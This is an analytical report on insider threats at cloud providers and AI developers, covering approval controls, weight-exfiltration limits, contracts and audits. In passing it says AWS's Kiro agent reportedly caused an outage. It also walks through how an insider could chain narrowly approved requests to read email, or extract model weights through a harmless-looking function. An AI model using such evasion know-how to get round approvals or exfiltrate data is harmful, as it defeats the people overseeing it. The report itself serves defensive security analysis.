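This premise is false if a "real check" has to catch every bad request. Nurses rarely checked doses independently, code reviewers missed planted flaws, and Microsoft's digital escorts often couldn't judge the commands they entered.

The argument can still hold with a weaker premise, that an approver makes a theft much less likely to succeed and much more likely to be discovered. An insider who asks for approval has to tell a colleague what they want to do. If the colleague refuses and reports the request, the insider may not get another try.

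Reporting refusals therefore matters a lot. Suppose that each approver would wrongly approve a malicious request one time in ten, and that an insider can try five approvers without any of them learning of earlier refusals. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If the first refusal starts an investigation, the chance stays at 10%.

Beekley and Bird explained that their approval system at Google records who approved and who refused each request, so an auditor can find the refusals. They said a team working across Google's products examines these records and suggests improvements, but they didn't say whether a refusal alerts anyone at the time.

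One insider can also pose as two people by taking over a colleague's workstation. To prevent this, Google requires confirmation on a secured phone. For the most sensitive code at AI companies, RAND suggests a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and accepting it. An attacker who controls several employees' computers then can't propose and approve a change overnight, and other people have a day to see it and object. A delay is cheaper than a secured phone for every approver, but it doesn't work for a command that has to run during an outage.

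### Whether exceptions are few and somebody notices them

Google says temporary grants for its most sensitive roles are exceedingly rare, but it gives no numbers for these grants or for uses of BAB's emergency flag.

Even if the premise is true, it shows only that no insider can act alone without being noticed, which is weaker than the original claim. An engineer who deploys unreviewed code in an emergency has still acted alone, even if a security team gets an alert. The weaker claim is probably the accurate one for services outside Google's strictest settings.

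Standing exceptions, such as a policy that turns BAB off, don't set off an alert, so an insider would have good reason to find out which services have them.

### Whether an approved action can hide a harmful one

An insider can hide much less in one exact command than in a long script or a few hours of membership in a role, but several narrow requests can still be harmful when combined.

Suppose an SRE wants to read one user's email. On Monday, the SRE proposes that the email service record more detail when a search fails, including the text it was trying to index. Searches really are failing, so the reviewer agrees. On Wednesday, the SRE asks a different colleague for access to those records to diagnose the fault, and the colleague agrees. On Friday, the SRE rebuilds the search index of the user's mailbox, a routine repair that a third colleague approves. The rebuild fails, and the text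 of the user's messages is now in records the SRE can read.

Each request had a plausible reason, and no approver saw all three. Requiring more approvals might not help, since another approver would probably also see only one step. Google monitors temporary grants and how people use them across the company, which might reveal the pattern afterwards. A fixed rule that no service may log the text of messages would be better, because it would block the first step whatever the reason for it. But somebody has to think of each such rule in advance.

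This premise seems the hardest to guarantee in principle, because approvers would have to foresee every consequence of what they approve. It is probably the weakest of the five for a service under Google's strictest settings, while coverage is the bigger concern for other services.

### What Google's published numbers measure

Google has published two numbers about how well zero-touch production works, and neither measures insider attacks.

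The better-known estimate is that zero-touch production could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of outages. Czapiński and Wolafka explained that Google engineers reached it by writing criteria for which outages were in scope, analyzing a sample of post-mortems (the reviews teams write after an outage), and extrapolating the result to all post-mortems. They added that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the controls, but didn't give the sample size or the amount saved.

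The 13% applies to outages that met the criteria. If half of all outages met them, the share of all outages would be about 6.5%. The 13% is also an estimate by Google's engineers of what might have happened, not a comparison of outages before and after the change.

The figure doesn't measure how well the controls prevent theft. Someone who copies a customer's messages normally causes no outage, so there is no post-mortem to analyze.

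The other number comes from Beekley and Bird, whose team halved its use of individually approved commands in 2022. They gave their talk before the year ended and didn't say how many commands there were. Without that count, it's unclear whether the fall was large enough to be impressive or small enough to be luck, such as from ten commands to five.

Fewer commands may improve security indirectly, because approvers have more time for each one and strange requests stand out more. But an insider may need only one command, and the figure doesn't show whether it would be blocked.

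### Working out the odds

Google worries about having many people with access because each additional person raises the chance of an event. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of causing one, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Czapiński and Wolafka assumed that each SRE has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that leads to a major outage, but didn't specify a period of time. On that assumption, the chance of at least one major outage is just under 1.4% for one team of 14 and just over 75% for 100 such teams, or 1,400 people.

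The same formula works for malice, though nobody outside Google knows the right inputs. All the inputs in the table below are invented except the 1,400 engineers from Google's example. In the table, each engineer has a 0.01% chance of attempting a theft, and an approver misses one attempt in ten.

| Situation | Chance of at least one successful theft |
|---|---|
| Engineers can act alone | 13% |
| One approver checks each request | 1.4% |
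| One approver, plus a 2% chance that someone takes over the approval system and uses it for a theft | 3.4% |
| Two independent approvers, plus the same 2% chance | 2.1% |

The 13% in the first row has nothing to do with Google's estimate about outages.

In this example, requiring one approver cuts the risk by about nine-tenths, even though approvers are far from perfect. Allowing for a takeover of the approval system raises the remaining risk from about 1.4% to about 3.4%, or 1 − (0.986 × 0.98). More than half of that total comes from the takeover, a single failure that affects every request at once.

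Adding a second approver brings the total down to 2.1% but doubles the number of approvals. A third would make almost no difference. No number of approvers can bring the total below 2%, because a person who controls the approval system doesn't need any of them. To reduce the risk further, the company has to make the approval system itself harder to take over, or add a separate control that still works after a takeover. This is the reasoning behind RAND's independent layers.

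The approvers may not be independent either. If both are rushing to end the same outage, or each assumes the other has read the script, they tend to miss the same attempts. At the extreme, the second approver misses everything the first one misses, and the total stays at 3.4%.

The result also depends heavily on the invented inputs. If the chance of a takeover were 0.1% instead of 2%, the total with one approver would be about 1.5%, and better approvers would be the more useful investment. A provider could estimate some of these inputs, for example by sending its approvers fake malicious requests and counting how many they approve.

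### Copying an AI model's weights

An AI model's weights are a useful test of the argument because they are very valuable and many programs need to read them. RAND lists five settings where a developer must protect them: training, research, the developer's own use of the model, the service it offers the public, and other organizations' premises.

Several programs that read a model's weights may run on a hyperscaler's machines. Training jobs save and reload the weights, and researchers' jobs adjust or study them. Inference servers, which answer users' questions, load them into memory in every region where the developer offers the model. Another system copies them to each new data center. All these programs legitimately need to read every weight, so an insider can pick whichever has the loosest controls.

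Coverage is probably the weakest premise when the argument is applied to model weights. Google exempts the iterative development of machine-learning code from human review, and RAND warns that popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) gives its users full access to the weights. Copies of the weights also exist in many buildings, where technicians and other staff can physically reach the machines.

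An insider can also easily hide a theft of weights inside an approved action, since a thief's program and a legitimate one both begin by reading the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight. It looks harmless, but an engineer could run it repeatedly until they had the whole model.

The weights of leading models are very large, which puts the thief at a disadvantage compared with someone stealing email. RAND estimated their size at a terabyte or more in 2024. At the 100 megabytes per second assumed earlier, an unreviewed job would take almost three hours to copy one terabyte. BAB's daily check could come too late, but if a security team stopped the job after 15 minutes, the thief would have only 9% of the model.

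### RAND's limits on people and output

RAND makes use of this size in its recommendations. It defines five security levels, and the third is meant to stop insiders and organized criminals. At that level, nobody can simply open the files that contain the weights. Researchers have to use one of three kinds of interface:

- functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts a user's text and returns only the model's answer
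- a machine that runs any code the researcher likes but strictly limits how much data can leave it
- a computer with no network connection, in a room that nobody may bring electronic devices into or take them out of

To illustrate the output limit, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy a terabyte. But RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the full model, because a compressed copy might work almost as well and even a quarter of some models might be dangerous. One researcher would then need about eight years, but someone using 50 researchers' accounts would need only two months. RAND therefore wants a fixed limit on the number of accounts with a quota.

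It also suggests letting up to 100 people run code under an output limit, 50 use the isolated computer and 20 make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy. With the invented 0.01% chance of malice per person, a group of 20 has about a 0.2% chance of including a thief, compared with 13% for a group of 1,400. These percentages don't account for the approval requirement.

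The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about limiting the number of people with access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to something like the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about output limits, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

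Even good protection for weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train a model. That knowledge exists in documents, conversations and people's heads, and no approval system can cover every conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to this knowledge. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even amateur attackers could readily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who talk too freely.

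### One developer's two-party control

Anthropic has adopted several of these ideas. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what the company calls two-party control. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until it was very difficult for a thief to copy a model before being detected.

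Anthropic doesn't promise that two-party control will stop every insider. The security standard it was meeting covers "basic" insiders, who can't get access to the systems that process weights, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. Two-party control restricts the people who can request temporary access, so Anthropic has put a control on its most dangerous insiders without committing to stop them. It also said it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

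This is probably an accurate description of what a second approver can do. An employee who regularly works with weights can give a good reason for needing them, and the approver can't easily tell what the employee will do with them. The limit on outgoing data matters more in this case because it still applies after approval.

### The cloud provider's staff

If a developer rents its machines, its approval system doesn't bind the provider's engineers. An insider at either company could try to steal the model weights, so they are only as safe as the weaker company's controls.

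Anthropic says that companies hosting its models must have controls equivalent to its own, including code review by more than one person, protection against insiders and approval of access. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka doubts this is enough. He argues that a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order a team to take the weights, and that the team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold them.

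Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, replied that the policy did not cover this threat. He doubted that providers had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current AI capabilities. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely, and guessed there was a 6% chance that within a year one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk.

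In Habryka's scenario, an executive wants the theft, whereas the original claim concerns a single insider. Multi-party authorization assumes that the second person might refuse, but here the requester and the approver may both be following the executive's orders. The weights could therefore be stolen even if all five premises were true. The deterrent for the executive would be the risk of prosecution and of losing customers.

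Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many potential insiders there are. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders if the group included everyone who can get access to systems that process weights. Readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he had been thinking only of people authorized to access the weights themselves, and he didn't believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had that authorization. He guessed that someone who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out.

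Contractors are another route. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. The incident shows that a developer's controls have to cover people at other companies too, although reaching a model isn't the same as copying its weights. The same commentary puts leading AI companies at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels.

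A developer could depend less on the provider's staff by using confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted outside a protected area of the chip. The protected area creates the key to the weights, never releases it, and runs only code that auditors have checked in advance. A provider's engineer could then control the rest of the machine and still be unable to read the weights. RAND recommends confidential computing from the fourth level up. However, it noted in 2024 that the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, so they would not have stopped a team with unlimited access to the machines.

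At the time, RAND thought the fifth level, meant to withstand the most capable governments, was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes specialized data centers that would meet it for models that have finished training, using existing technology. They would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use devices that let data flow in only one direction. But their software is fixed, connections are limited and few people can enter, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most commercial models will probably stay in ordinary data centers, where engineers need to update software and repair machines.

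## How customers learn about these controls

An AI developer or a bank that rents machines from a large cloud provider can't watch the provider's engineers at work. It has to infer what they can do from the provider's own descriptions, the contract, auditors' reports, and records of past events.

| Information | What it can establish | What a customer can do if it proves wrong or reveals a fault |
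|---|---|---|
| Description | How the provider says its controls work | Complain, go to a regulator, or leave |
| Contractual promise | What the provider has agreed to do | Claim for breach, within the contract's limits |
| Auditor's report | Whether controls worked in the cases the auditor tested, during a stated period | Press the provider to fix the fault |
| Record of an event | What happened in one case | Investigate, protect the data, and use the record as evidence |

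Suppose a provider says that engineers need a colleague's approval to open a mailbox. The provider's description explains how approval works, and a contract could make a missing approval a breach. An auditor might find that some approvals were missing last year, and an event record might show when an engineer opened a particular mailbox. Some providers also offer access logs, which show some accesses, and customer approval, which restricts some accesses, but these features don't reveal how the internal controls work.

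### Descriptions and their dates

Google's descriptions are the most detailed, but its papers on Binary Authorization for Borg and on production services date from May and June 2024. Each carries a notice that it represents "the status quo as of the time it was written" and that Google's policies and systems may change. Google has since started using AI agents in production, so a customer can't assume that every approval rule or emergency route from 2024 still works the same way.

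AWS's page on operator access is undated, so customers can't tell whether it describes this year's controls or those of several years ago.

The page also describes stricter limits on AWS's access to customer data than its contract does. AWS writes there that its operations never require it to access, copy or move a customer's data without the customer's "knowledge and authorization". The AWS Customer Agreement lets AWS access content when needed to maintain or provide its services, and doesn't require it to tell the customer each time. The agreement also supersedes earlier "representations" on its subject, so a customer who relied on the page might find those stricter limits hard to enforce.

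### What the contracts promise

In its Customer Agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS (2026) promises not to access or use customers' content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law. This forbids misuse, such as an engineer opening a database out of curiosity, but doesn't commit AWS to any particular control against it. For example, an engineer could open a database to repair it without a colleague's approval, and AWS would still be keeping its promise.

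AWS makes a much stronger promise about its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath the virtual machines it rents out as EC2 instances. In the Service Terms of May 2026, AWS (2026) states that its personnel have "no technical means or APIs" for reading or changing content on these machines or on encrypted storage volumes attached to them. A customer could cite a single command that lets an engineer read a virtual machine's memory as proof of a breach, whatever the engineer's reason for using it.

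The Nitro promise doesn't cover every place where AWS keeps data, so if a customer copies a file from an EC2 machine to a separate storage service, it doesn't cover the copy. AWS also promises that access to Nitro's administrative commands always requires authorization, but the clause doesn't require a second person to give it.

Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* says that Google will authorize employees and contractors to access customer data "only as strictly necessary to comply with Instructions". Those instructions include providing, securing and monitoring the service, so they can cover maintenance. An appendix commits Google to code review, access logs, and records of changes to people's access rights, but doesn't mention MPA or BAB.

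The appendix is more specific about buildings and disks. An electronic key card for a data center requires approval from the employee's manager and the data center's director. Two independent validators must confirm that Google has erased an old disk. For an engineer's access to live data, Google promises that its systems grant only "approved access rights" but doesn't specify who approves them. Google could probably replace its MPA rule with another control without breaching the contract, which lets it change its security measures unless the change materially reduces the security of the services.

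Microsoft comes closest to putting an internal rule for its engineers into a general contract. In the April 2025 edition of its Data Protection Addendum, Microsoft (2025) accepts a contractual obligation to allow "no standing access by Microsoft personnel to Customer Data" and to limit the duration of any necessary access. The addendum requires "management oversight" of access, which is looser than Lockbox's rule that a manager approves each request.

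The promise covers a defined group of products called Core Online Services, along with professional services such as technical support. Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* lists products with different rules. Bing, for example, falls outside the addendum, and GitHub has its own data protection agreement. For an optional tool that scans a customer's data in other companies' clouds, Microsoft promises management oversight but makes no promise about standing access. Customers therefore have to check the terms for each product they use.

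| Contract | Operative words on staff access | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Customer Agreement | "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" | Which controls apply and who approves |
| AWS Service Terms, for Nitro | "no technical means or APIs" | Data held outside the covered machines and volumes |
| Google's addendum | "only as strictly necessary to comply with Instructions" | Whether a second person must approve |
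| Microsoft's addendum, April 2025 | "no standing access" | How long temporary access lasts, and who approves each use |

### What a broken promise is worth

A customer that proves a breach may recover little. AWS's standard agreement caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $10,000 a month on a database service could recover at most $120,000, even if an engineer had copied trade secrets worth millions. The agreement also excludes liability for lost profits and for the value of the customer's content. These limits don't apply where the law forbids them, and large customers can probably negotiate better ones.

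Google and Microsoft both promise to notify customers without undue delay after becoming aware of a security incident. This obligation doesn't apply if an engineer copies a mailbox and nobody at the company notices.

Providers also change their contracts. AWS can revise its agreement by posting a new version on its website, and Microsoft issued a new edition of its addendum in November 2026. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026), an earlier revision that May gave customers 30 days' notice, down from six months, before a new AI vendor can have access to their data. Customers worried about insiders therefore have less time to ask how the vendor controls its staff.

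### What an auditor tests

Providers mostly answer detailed questions about their controls with System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A SOC 2 report covers security and may also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, so it is much more useful for judging whether engineers follow the rules.

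The criteria let the provider choose its controls. One provider might say that a manager approves each temporary grant of access. For a Type II report, the auditor would judge whether this control is suitable, ask for a list of the period's grants, pick a sample, and check that each sampled grant has an approval dated before it began. The report would record missing approvals as an exception. Another provider might promise only a quarterly review of who has access. The auditor would test that instead, and both providers could get a favorable opinion.

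An auditor's sample, like a provider's own spot checks of approvals, is more likely to catch frequent failures than a single theft. If 10% of a provider's grants lack approval and the auditor checks 25 at random, the chance that all 25 have approval is 0.9^25, or about 7%. If only 1% lack approval, that chance rises to about 78%.

AWS publishes its reports more often than the other contracts require. It issues SOC 2 reports twice a year, each covering 12 months, according to AWS's *SOC FAQs*. The spring 2026 reports cover 188 services from April 2025 to March 2026, according to AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026). That period includes the interruption reportedly caused by AWS's Kiro agent, so a customer could check the SOC 2 report to see how the auditor tested approval of production access before and after Amazon made peer review mandatory. Google promises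 in its contract to provide an updated SOC 2 report every year for the services on a published list.

Customers can get these reports but usually must agree to keep them confidential. The public gets a SOC 3 report, which is shorter and includes the auditor's opinion but not the detailed tests or their results. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), for example, covers October 2023 to September 2024 and includes a statement by AWS management that its controls were effective. Such a report shows that an auditor examined the company's controls, but not how many access grants the auditor sampled or how many lacked approval. AWS posts its SOC 3 report on its website. Google's *SOC 3* also describes Google's report as public, but directs customers to request it through a portal.

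Customers may also be able to send their own auditors. Google allows this where privacy law requires it, and otherwise counts the customer's review of its certificates and SOC reports as the audit. It can charge a fee and object to an unsuitable auditor. Microsoft allows a further audit if its existing reports can't reasonably meet the customer's legal requirements. The customer has to pay for both Microsoft's time and the auditor's, which probably makes an audit too expensive for most small companies. Microsoft promises to promptly correct any serious failure to comply that the audit finds.

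### An outside review of AWS's strongest claim

AWS has also paid for a review of its claims about Nitro. Redford and Kuan, of the security firm NCC Group, examined the system's architecture in early 2023, focusing on specific claims about the commands AWS's operators can use. They found no gaps in the design that would undermine those claims.

NCC Group's review provides better evidence about one control than a general audit would. It examined how AWS develops and deploys the commands, and considered employees who could write their code or assign people to roles, as well as the operators. The review therefore covered both administrative access and the software supply chain. AWS says the restrictions are part of the system's design and that even its most privileged operators cannot bypass them.

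The review did not assess the firmware or the Nitro hypervisor, which is the software that keeps virtual machines apart. A flaw in either could let someone read a customer's data without using any of the commands that NCC Group examined. The review also describes the system as it was in 2023, and AWS chose the claims that NCC Group evaluated. A customer would learn more from regular reviews in which the reviewer could choose what to attack.

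### What public standards require

The US government's main catalog of security controls, NIST Special Publication 800-53, includes two versions of MPA. AC-3(2) requires two people to approve selected privileged commands or other actions, and CM-5(4) requires two people to approve selected changes to a system. A companion document, SP 800-53B, sets baselines of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but none of them includes either control.

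FedRAMP, the program through which US agencies authorize cloud services, built its Revision 5 requirements on these baselines and added neither control. A provider could therefore qualify, even at the high level, without requiring a second person for each dangerous command. An agency can still demand dual authorization. The moderate and high baselines do require separation of duties, but this doesn't stop an engineer whose duties already include reading the data.

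Germany's Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, known as C5, focuses more on what providers tell customers. Its 2020 edition requires providers to limit privileged access to what the task needs, set time limits on it based on risk, and log what privileged users do. Another criterion calls for the provider to tell the customer if staff access the customer's unencrypted data without prior consent, including the time and reason. The contract can exclude this duty, so a customer that sees a C5 report should also check its contract.

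The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has similar rules in version 4 of its Cloud Controls Matrix. Privileged roles must expire, and different roles must control data, encryption keys and logs. Under the matrix, providers should also let customers help approve agreed high-risk roles, where applicable. It doesn't require a second approver for every privileged action. Many providers publish their answers to the Alliance's questionnaire, which makes providers easier to compare, but an answer that no auditor has checked is only the provider's description.

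None of these labels proves that a provider uses MPA, so customers need to ask whether the provider included MPA among its controls and whether an auditor tested it.

### How customers heard about failures

Customers usually notice an outage themselves. UniSuper knew without being told that its private cloud was gone, although it needed Google to explain why. Customers have a much harder time discovering that someone has read their data or that a control is weak.

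| Case | How the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A Google engineer's misuse of access in 2010 | Press reports | Google had already dismissed the engineer |
| Microsoft's digital escorts | ProPublica's investigation | About a decade after the arrangement began |
| The AWS interruption involving Kiro | The Financial Times | About two months |

In these cases, reporters sometimes gave the public information that no description or audit had provided. The cases don't show how often providers fail to tell their customers, because outsiders can't count failures that never became public.

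The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, examined an attack by outsiders in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organizations, including the State Department. The Board didn't find that an employee had helped them, but the key gave them the kind of access that a cloud provider tries to deny to any single person.

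Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer. The State Department noticed suspicious activity on June 15, 2023, about a month after the intrusion began, and told Microsoft the next day. The department could detect the activity because it had paid for more detailed logs than many customers had.

In September 2023 Microsoft published an account of how the hackers had probably obtained the key, from a file created when a system crashed. It later realized it had no evidence that such a file had contained the key, but didn't correct the account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Until then, a customer assessing Microsoft's controls would have had the wrong idea of what had failed.

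The Board recommended that cloud providers include essential security logs at no extra charge, improve how they notify victims, and disclose more about incidents and vulnerabilities, including vulnerabilities that don't require customers to install a fix. Microsoft accepted all 16 recommendations that applied to it. In June 2024 it began publishing identifiers for critical cloud vulnerabilities that it had already fixed. These identifiers cover software flaws, but not an engineer's misuse of access that works as designed.

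In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Board's. The Board had been the most visible supporter of the recommendations, which were never binding, and it could no longer check whether they had been carried out.

### What financial regulators can demand

Financial regulators in the European Union can get information that ordinary customers can't. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, they designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector in November 2025. The list includes companies belonging to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

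Regulators can inspect these suppliers' premises, recommend changes and demand documents. They can fine a supplier that refuses to provide information. Their remit covers security and risk management, so they could ask who approves an engineer's access or examine a sample of emergency access uses. The law doesn't prescribe MPA, and a supplier's designation doesn't mean regulators have tested its MPA controls.

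The act also requires banks to secure rights of access, inspection and audit in contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions. A European bank may therefore be able to investigate a provider's controls more thoroughly than an AI developer on the standard terms can. Regulators don't routinely publish their findings, so a developer using the same machines can't count on seeing them.

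### Questions to put to a provider

A customer who asks a general question, such as "Do you protect our data from your employees?", will probably get a general answer. The table lists four narrower questions and what the three providers have said publicly about them.

| Question | Google | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which services do the strictest staff-access controls cover? | Partly: foundational services and four other named ones, but no full list | Partly: Core Online Services have no standing access, with product exceptions | Partly: the Nitro promise and some other named services |
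| Who can approve access? | Another authorized person, often a teammate | A manager, for Microsoft 365 | No general answer |
| How often do engineers use emergency access? | "Exceedingly rare" grants for the most sensitive roles, but no number | No published figure | No published figure |
| Who can change the policy? | A BAB policy change needs review, but Google gives less detail on its access policies | No clear answer for Lockbox's rules | No single operator can change the critical protections in KMS, but there is no general answer |

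On the first question, a customer should name the products it uses and ask about the internal services those products depend on. A strict rule for a database is less useful if an engineer can get the same data from a backup system. The customer should also ask about both routes into production, since a provider may require approval for logins but allow exceptions to code review.

A customer who asks the second question also needs to ask whether the approver sees each command or grants several hours of broad access. Other useful questions are whether approvers understand the work and whether a refusal alerts anyone.

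The customer should ask how many times engineers used emergency access in the past year, how many of those uses lacked a second person's approval, and how many the reviewers found unjustified. A low number of uses could mean that engineers rarely need emergency access, or that the provider counts only some of its exceptions, so the customer should also ask for a separate count of standing exceptions.

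The customer should ask how many people must approve each policy change, whether the requester can choose the approvers, and whether the same rule applies to changes to the lists of approvers.

A provider may reasonably refuse to name its approvers or reveal exactly how its alarms work, but a yearly count of emergency uses would help an attacker much less. Google already tracks which of its systems conform to BAB and publishes the results internally, so it could give customers a summary without measuring anything new.
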